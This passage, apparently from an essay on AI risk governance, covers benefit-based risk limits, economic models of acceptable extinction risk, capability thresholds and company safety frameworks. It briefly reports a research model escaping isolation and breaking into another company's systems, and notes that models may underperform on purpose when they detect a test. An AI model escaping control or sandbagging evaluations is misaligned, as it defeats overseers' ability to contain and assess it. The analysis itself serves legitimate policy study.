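where p is the yearly probability of the accident, L is the loss if it happens, and B is the yearly benefit after ordinary costs. Take the invented limit of a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of ten deaths. If a regulator values each death at £2 million, L is £20 million and the expected loss is £20,000 a year. The limit is then right for an activity with a benefit of £20,000 a year. If the benefit doubles, so does the acceptable probability at every severity, to 1 in 500 for ten deaths and 1 in 50,000 for a thousand. On logarithmic axes the whole line moves up and keeps its slope. The benefit sets the constant C, and the exponent α still depends on how fast the loss grows with the number of deaths.

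The slope does change if the benefit grows with the severity. A dam ten times as large may water ten times as much farmland and drown ten times as many people if it bursts. B and L then both rise tenfold, so the acceptable probability stays the same. AI may be such a case. The economist Charles Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the circumstances where it would raise living standards most.

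Passing the test is not enough if a cheap safety measure would reduce the risk further, and ALARP is meant to cover such cases.

Koessler and colleagues treat benefits as the key consideration in choosing a risk threshold for AI. They cite Google's 2018 commitment that, where there is a material risk of harm, it will proceed only if "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". They call this threshold very vague because much depends on how Google applies it.

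### Starr and the risks people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society already accepts for a given benefit. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, driving and hunting with the money people spent on them or earned from them. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit went with eight times the risk, whereas under p × L < B the acceptable risk would only double.

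Starr wanted to use such figures to judge new technologies. He counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that number as a criterion for nuclear plants. He later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per person per year (quoted in Khlaaf and West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). He reasoned that people normally accept risks of that size in routine living. HSE sets the same limit for members of the public.

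This method assumes that society weighed the four deaths against the electricity and judged the trade fair. But Griesmeyer and Okrent's doubts about inferring preferences from accident records apply just as much when the records include benefits. For example, the victims may have had no other work available.

Psychologists later asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought existing risks were too high, and the risks they perceived were only weakly related to the benefits they perceived. But they said they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities. So Starr seems to have been right that people will accept more risk in return for greater benefits, but wrong to assume that existing risks already reflect this.

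### Shipping's ratio of deaths to economic value

Analysts working on rules for the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, turned a ratio of this kind into a limit curve. For passenger ships they took the ratio from aviation, dividing yearly deaths in scheduled air travel by the industry's contribution to national income. They then multiplied that ratio by a ship's economic value to get the expected deaths per year that the ship is allowed to cause.

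Suppose the ratio is one death per £1 billion. A ferry that adds £10 million a year to the economy would then be allowed 0.01 expected deaths a year. The analysts spread this total along a line of slope −1. If accidents can kill between one and 1,000 people, C must be about 0.0013, because setting it to 0.01 would permit 7.5 times the intended total. In the analysts' examples, taking economic value into account makes the limits for different types of ship vary by a factor of ten to a hundred.

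The method relies on Starr's assumption, because it takes the balance between deaths and income in aviation as the right one for ships. Its developers also recognized that it doesn't suit activities that produce great economic value with few workers in remote places, such as offshore oil and gas. AI can also produce great economic value with few workers, though it isn't remote. At one death per £1 billion, the method would allow an AI company that added £100 billion a year to the economy to cause 100 expected deaths a year. The developers also wanted regulators to apply other tests, including limits on individual risk.

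### How the curvature of utility sets the accepted risk

Jones applies the rule to everyone at once. In his first model, running advanced AI for a year raises each person's consumption by 10% but has a probability δ of killing everyone. To compare the gain with the risk, he needs a price for a year of life. A typical American figure is $250,000, while consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

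If δ is 1%, a year of running the AI has an expected loss of 0.01 × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop immediately. The gain and the loss both affect everyone in every later year, so population size and the length of the future cancel out. Jones made up the 1% and 2% values as illustrations, but they show that a twofold error in estimating δ can reverse the decision.

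Even at 1%, people should stop eventually. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they stop depends on the curvature of utility, which economists describe with a number γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth this many years' consumption:

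- γ = 1: 6 + log c
- γ = 2: 7c − 1
- γ = 3: 6.5c² − 0.5

All three formulas give 6 today. With δ at 1%, people should stop when the value reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain of 10% a year. Solving for c gives the results in the table.

| γ | Consumption when people stop, as a multiple of today's | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
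| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The drop between the first two rows is so large because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. If consumption would otherwise stay as it is, people should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, because a 6-in-7 chance of a utility of 7 gives an expected utility of 6, the same as today's.

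In the second model, Jones assumes that the risk is one-off and that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. This makes the gamble less attractive and halves the highest acceptable risk to about 7%. At γ = 3, the limit falls to 2.6%. At γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

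Longer lives can raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value in the model the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to 30%. With later years discounted at 1%, halving the death rate makes a person's expected future a third more valuable, which by itself justifies a 25% risk of losing it.

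### Willingness to pay, and the price of a year of life

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower limits from similar equations. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.) In their main case, growth continues at 1.75% a year without transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. With it, growth is 30% a year, but there is a one-off risk of human extinction at the start. A planner who acts for humanity and discounts the future at 3% a year would accept at most a 45% chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5, the value they consider realistic. At γ = 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000.

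Even with the same curvature (γ = 2) and 10% growth in both models, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk, more than 5,000 times as much as Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the gap comes from how much each model values a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, so subsistence for an American who consumes $40,000 a year would be less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones's figure is six. Redoing Growiec and Prettner's main calculation with Jones's figure raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their low limit therefore depends on valuing life far more than people's own choices suggest.

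Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. For this they use γ = 1, which values a year of life at about 11 years' consumption, much closer to Jones's figure. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so this would set people back by only seven years. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25%.

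The paper compares these figures with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and concludes that the world invests far too little. The calculation gives the value of removing the risk, which research may fail to do. Even so, the gap is so wide that the conclusion would probably hold under much more modest assumptions.

Another of their results shows how much the discount rate matters. In the main case, the planner would build an AI certain to kill everyone if it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date counts for less than 0.3% of the total. Someone who gives future generations more weight would reject this trade-off.

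### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. He argues that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if their yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

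(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That number depends heavily on its assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If success gave people the 1,400-year lifespan but they discounted future years at 3%, it would fall to about 44%.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence can also make it safer, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different rates of progress in safety. If the risk falls by 10% of its current value each year and nobody discounts the future, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 19%. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would probably have saved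 most of them.

In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom calls this kind of argument for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, but that it's worth working out what those interests imply. On that reading, the 97% is the break-even point for existing people's interests alone, rather than a limit on acceptable risk.

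### When faster technology lowers the total risk

Advanced technology might also reduce the risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If the world must pass through a stage with a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is nearly 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5%. Slowing down would prolong the stage and raise the total risk. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, even at later stages, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

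They also give a reason to expect later stages to be safer, based on the same curvature as in Jones's model. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and fall later.

The argument is about speeding up all technology together, so it gives much less support to speeding up AI while the means of controlling it improve at their old pace. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and accelerating the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. The result also changes if the danger comes from developing each new technology rather than from living with it. If developing each one carries a fixed risk, developing them sooner brings any catastrophe forward without making it less likely.

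### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these models treat extinction as a finite loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how a cost-benefit calculation can break down when a loss has no limit. Writing about climate change, he asked how much people should give up today to guarantee a little extra consumption in a future that might be disastrously poor. The poorer people are, the more a little extra is worth to them. With γ = 2, it becomes four times as valuable each time their consumption halves, so the answer depends on how quickly the probability of further halvings falls.

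If each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before, it adds only 0.4 times as much to the total, so the total is finite. If instead the probability of n halvings falls only in proportion to 1/n⁴, ten halvings contribute 4¹⁰/10⁴, or about 100, and twenty contribute 4²⁰/20⁴, or about 7 million. The contributions keep growing, so the total is infinite. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. Weitzman argued that limited data leave scientists with such a distribution for extreme warming, because they are unsure even how wide their uncertainty should be. Taken literally, his theorem implies that society should sacrifice almost everything now to insure against the worst futures.

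William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, because it needs both a fat tail and a utility function that makes near-zero consumption infinitely bad. People don't treat ruin as infinitely bad in practice, since they cross roads despite a small chance of being killed. Another economist, Robert Pindyck, pointed out that the answer becomes finite if there is a cap on the value of extra consumption.

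Weitzman agreed that there must be some limit to how far consumption can fall, and thought the main lesson was how much the answer depends on that limit. In the example with 1/n⁴, if the limit is about a thousandth of today's level, the sum stops after ten halvings at about 180. If the limit is a millionth, the sum is about 10 million. Nobody has evidence that could settle which limit is right.

The theorem applies less directly to extinction than to a ruined world, because its infinite value comes from desperately poor survivors and extinction leaves none. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so in his models extinction deprives people of the good years they would have had, which is a large but finite loss.

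### Who gains, who is at risk and who does the sums

The rule p × L < B adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose a plant brings its owner £40,000 a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing all ten of its neighbours. If each death is valued at £2 million, the expected loss is £20,000 a year, so the plant passes. It passes whether or not the owner compensates the neighbours, even though paying each of them £2,000 a year might get them to agree to the risk and would still leave the owner £20,000 better off.

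If a disaster could kill everyone, people would have to be compensated beforehand. Jones's price for a year of life is based on valuing a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. At that value, compensation for a 1% chance of death would be about $100,000 per person. A company that imposed a one-off 1% risk of extinction would therefore owe the 340 million people in the United States about $34 trillion. The gains from AI might exceed that, but no company could pay it in advance.

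People would also disagree about how much risk to accept even if they agreed on every fact. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption should accept up to a 4% chance of extinction a year in return for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. Bostrom likewise concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable. A single limit for everyone therefore favours some people's interests over others'.

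The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. If people demand far lower risks when they have no choice, as Starr's data suggested, the risk a patient would accept for surgery is a poor guide to the risk a company may impose on the public. An elected government could consent on its citizens' behalf, but not on behalf of people in other countries.

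Ignoring benefits is also unfair to some people. A patient who dies waiting for a cure that a strict limit delayed suffers a loss they didn't choose. *Risk within Reason*, an article on how society manages risks to life, warns that spending to reduce a risk is likely to be extravagant when the people at risk don't share the cost. These are good reasons to count benefits, but they don't justify letting the people who profit most estimate them.

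*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept even more. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk. Competition could also make them feel forced to gamble.

The rule gives these decision-makers an extra number to adjust. Under a limit based on severity, a developer who wants approval can understate only the probability and the size of the harm. If benefits count too, a developer in Jones's first model who forecasts 10% growth instead of 5% can justify twice the yearly risk of extinction, with no new evidence about safety. Khlaaf and West say Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the decision to others, and they object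 that AI developers now set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

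## Limits on what AI systems can do instead of limits on probability

AI developers mostly set limits without naming a probability. In their safety policies, they list things a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model can do them. Researchers call such a limit a capability threshold. Defenders of these thresholds accept that probability matters, but they argue that nobody can yet estimate the chance of serious harm from AI well enough to base decisions on it, whereas a company can test what its model can do.

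### Why companies test capabilities

Koessler and colleagues set out this view in 2024. They begin by conceding that, in principle, a company should use a risk threshold, which is a limit stated directly as a probability and a severity of harm. A company can stay within every capability threshold and still put people in too much danger, because it may have limited the wrong capabilities.

In practice, they argue, the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past AI incidents, so estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgement. The worst harms are rare, and some may be of kinds nobody has thought of. Developers poorly understand why their systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers and weak points in society's defences.

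A model's capabilities are easier to measure than the probability that it will cause harm, and they account for much of the risk. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help terrorists design poisons. But the danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are and how well others have prepared. The amount of computation used to train a model is even easier to measure, but it is a much worse guide to risk. The EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk, while Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only to select models for closer inspection.

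They recommend a compromise in which a company first decides what probability of a harm it accepts. It then works out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level, and uses the answer to help set its capability thresholds. From then on, it decides mainly by testing the model. It may also compare a risk estimate with the accepted probability, but an estimate above the limit should lead to a step such as notifying the board or commissioning more tests, and shouldn't settle the decision by itself. If estimates become more reliable, companies can rely on them more.

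### From an accepted probability to a capability threshold

A risk model connects the two kinds of limit. It sets out the steps from something an AI model can do to the harm that might follow. Invented numbers show how this works. Take the increase of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, and treat it as the most a company will accept per year. Suppose that five people with basic laboratory training try to make such a weapon each year, and that one in 50 of them gets the materials without the authorities noticing. If the AI model raises each person's chance of completing the laboratory work by u, the yearly chance of a weapon rises by about

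5 × 1/50 × u = u/10

The increase stays within 1 in 10,000 only if u is at most 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percentage points), which is the capability threshold for a model without safeguards.

No realistic experiment could check whether a model stays below a threshold of 0.1 percentage points. If researchers gave 200 volunteers a harmless version of the laboratory work with the model's help, and another 200 the same work without it, an improvement of 0.1 percentage points would mean an average of 0.2 extra successes. The company therefore adds safeguards. If these stop 99 of every 100 would-be attackers from getting useful help, the threshold rises to 10 percentage points, or 20 extra successes among 200 volunteers, which the experiment would probably detect. The company can then release a model with these safeguards if it adds less than 10 points, but a more capable model needs better safeguards first.

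The threshold is only as accurate as the other inputs. If 50 people try each year instead of five, the threshold drops to one percentage point, and an intelligence agency is more likely than a company to know which number is right. The period over which harm is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within a year could fail to cover the harm from such a weapon.

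The probability the company accepts also depends on the shape of the limit curve. The invented proportional limit allows a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an event with 100 deaths. If the weapon would kill 10,000 people, the limit is one in a million, and the threshold with safeguards falls from 10 percentage points to 0.1. Under the invented limit with α = 2, the threshold is 0.0001 percentage points. Two companies with the same tests and risk model would therefore need very different thresholds if they disagreed about the exponent.

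In 2024, companies seemed to skip most of this calculation. Koessler and colleagues observed that they mainly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. This can make a threshold needlessly strict if attackers have no access to the model or society improves its defences, or too lax if more people are trying to cause harm than the company imagines.

### What the company frameworks contain

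At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. The commitments put no number on severity or probability.

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored even lower on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the rest below 10%. No company combined a severity with a probability, and none described how it had chosen its tolerance.

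The graders, who worked at SaferAI, scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did. They also assumed that a company ought to state a probability. Someone who thinks the estimates are too poor to use wouldn't count a missing probability as a fault, so the low marks are more useful as a description of current practice than as a criticism of it. But the grading also found gaps that should concern supporters of capability thresholds. For example, no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% limit on how often users can get round them. Without such a standard, the company in the invented example couldn't know whether its threshold should be 10 percentage points or one.

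A few companies gave figures for severity. xAI's was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. It set no criteria for accepting the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

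Anthropic came closer to setting a probability, but it used words rather than a number. Its standard for one level of safeguards required it to be "highly unlikely" that people with realistic resources could consistently get information from its systems that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm. "Highly unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

Companies may have become better at assessing risk since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its work with various outside testers. More testing makes capability thresholds more dependable, but it doesn't show how much risk the company accepts.

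### OpenAI's thresholds in use

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. Some thresholds are precise. For example, one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An evaluator could check whether this threshold has been met, but meeting it doesn't imply any particular probability of deaths.

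In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

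Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra neared that threshold. Outsiders who can compare only lists of capabilities and safeguards will struggle to tell whether the new version accepts more risk than the old one. Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason for stating a tolerance, because anyone could then see if the company weakened it.

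OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in places such as California and the EU. It sets a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says there that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for those levels. It decides using capability tiers and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

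OpenAI builds in some caution by treating the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to make it do more. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. But without an accepted probability of harm, nobody can say how large a safety margin this caution provides.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. OpenAI described full safety cases, the structured safety arguments used in other industries, as an "aspirational north star", and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

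In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

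A safety case's main claim could be a probability, such as a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 of an incident with 50 deaths, with evidence for each step of the argument. The November document instead focuses on which safeguards OpenAI relies on at each stage. During research these are mainly isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI thinks it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A capability threshold that applied only at release would not have prevented that.

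In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases will stop dangerous models. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let progress continue, and companies could end up carrying on as before with the auditors' approval. He compares pacing by safety cases to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Capability thresholds carry the same danger if a company starts building safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold.

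### What the laws define

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its severity, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The words "foreseeable and material" are the law's only measure of how probable the harm must be.

New York's legislature originally passed its RAISE Act with a higher threshold: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It has since amended the act to follow California's definition, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Neither law sets an acceptable probability for these harms.

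HSE's limit for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. The American laws set a number of deaths, which is the horizontal axis of an F-N diagram, but no frequency, which is the vertical axis. They also have no higher class, so an incident that kills 51 people falls under the same definition as one that kills everyone. A hundred incidents with 40 deaths each would all fall outside that definition.

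SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to be vague, because the state could more easily enforce a promise to keep some risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to minimise it "sufficiently".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has stricter requirements for how risk is assessed. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm and define tiers of risk by what a model can do, but they still choose the acceptable level themselves. The table shows the wording used in place of a limit on probability.

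| Document | Severity | Wording in place of an acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "severe risks" | "intolerable" |
| EU code of practice | systemic risks | "acceptable", as the company decides |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "sufficiently minimized" |
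| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, as graded in 2025 | "catastrophic harm" | "highly unlikely" |
| Google DeepMind, as graded in 2025 | "severe harm" | "heightened risk" |

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, so a limit on the total risk of a cyberattack would make an AI company responsible for attacks it had nothing to do with. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the marginal risk, which is the increase that the AI causes. They would state the limit as an absolute number, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. For a harm that only AI could cause, such as a model escaping human control, the marginal risk equals the total risk.

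It is difficult to choose a baseline for measuring the increase. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The Anthropic standard graded in 2025 compared it with "other available tools", a baseline that changes whenever somebody releases a better model.

Suppose each new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, compared with the best model already on the market. Ten releases in a row could each add exactly that much, raising the yearly chance by 1 in 1,000 while every company stayed within its limit. If every increase were instead measured from the fixed level before the first release, the second release would break the limit.

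Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, so each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

One argument for the moving baseline is that a company prevents nothing by withholding help that anyone can already get from a free model. A fixed baseline also becomes stricter over time. By 2030, a model might easily beat the tools of 2021 while offering an attacker nothing new, and its safeguards would then inconvenience users for no benefit. But someone still has to track the total increase since 2021. A company could report that figure alongside the increase over current models, and a regulator could limit the first while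 using the second to decide which safeguards are worth having.

A comparison with the baseline is also of little use if the baseline was never acceptable. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers often compare AI with people or older software that nobody formally certified as safe. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard for military AI because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people.

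### The probability inside a capability threshold

Critics of capability thresholds argue that they contain a judgement about probability even if nobody writes it down. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it.

Running the earlier example in reverse shows this. Suppose a company never chose an acceptable probability but decided that a model could add up to 10 percentage points to a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work, with safeguards that stop nine out of ten attackers. It has then accepted an increase in the yearly chance of a biological weapon of up to 1 in 1,000 if there are five attempts a year, or about 1 in 100 if there are 50.

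A defender of capability thresholds can reply that these figures are no better than the guesses behind them, and that publishing one would make it seem more reliable than it is. That is a good reason not to publish a single number, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because even a wide range can sometimes show whether a company meets a limit. Here both ends of the range are above 1 in 10,000, so the company would fail that limit whichever guess was right. A range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 would include the limit, so the company would have to decide on other grounds.

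Hiding the judgement about acceptable risk also affects who makes it. Koessler and colleagues favour capability thresholds for now, but they think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concluded that these decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. Ministers can hardly make them from a list of an AI system's laboratory skills unless someone tells them what chance of an attack those skills imply.

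### The incentive to produce low estimates

The best reply to these critics is that setting a limit on probability changes the estimates. Once a company knows that it may accept a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, it has a strong reason to produce an estimate of 1 in 20,000. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of an estimate to get the answer they want, with a "veneer of plausibility".

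An assessor can make a risk look much smaller with only a little dishonesty. An attack with a biological weapon might have five stages: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing enough of it, turning it into a usable form and releasing it. If the assessor halves the probability of each stage, which is well within the range of reasonable disagreement, the estimated probability of the whole attack falls by a factor of 32.

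Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor and bringing in more people from outside the company. This would make it hard for anyone to steer the final estimate, but it would not correct optimism that all the assessors shared. If five honest estimates are each half the true value, their product is 1/32 of the true value. Koessler and colleagues also want regulators to check companies' estimates, and think regulators may need to make their own.

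Capability thresholds are open to manipulation too. A company can test a model half-heartedly, or decide that a worrying result doesn't quite fit a threshold's description. The model may also perform below its ability when it detects a test. But an outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat a capability test, and if the result differs, the company has to explain why. With a probability estimate, the evaluator can often only dispute the assumptions. Being able to repeat the test is probably the strongest practical advantage of capability thresholds, but it depends on outsiders getting access. The Commons committee noted that the British government's AI Security Institute can test new models before release only if the companies cooperate. OpenAI has asked the US Congress for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities.

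## How small a probability evidence can establish

An outside evaluator can repeat a capability test but would find it much harder to check a claim that some disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance. Any limit that falls as severity rises eventually requires claims about very small probabilities. The invented proportional limit, for example, allows at most a 1-in-100-million chance per year of a million deaths. A regulator who adopts this limit needs a way to tell whether a project meets it.

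### Trials without a failure

The simplest evidence is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. If each trial has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without harm, 3/n is an upper bound on the probability of harm at 95% confidence, not an estimate of it. After 300 such trials the bound is 1 in 100, but the true probability could be far lower, or zero.

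Engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to support aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. A developer who tries a million prompts on a model and gets no dangerous answer can claim an upper bound of 3 in a million on the probability of a dangerous answer per prompt. If users then send a billion prompts a day, there could be as many as 3,000 dangerous answers a day without exceeding that bound. The bound also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones, and attackers look for prompts that nobody has tested.

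### Why testing can't certify critical software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider how confident an observer should be that a program will keep running without failure. If the observer starts with no view about its failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting another million. For even odds on a billion more hours, the observer has to watch it for a billion first. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million more must already have roughly that much confidence before the test begins.

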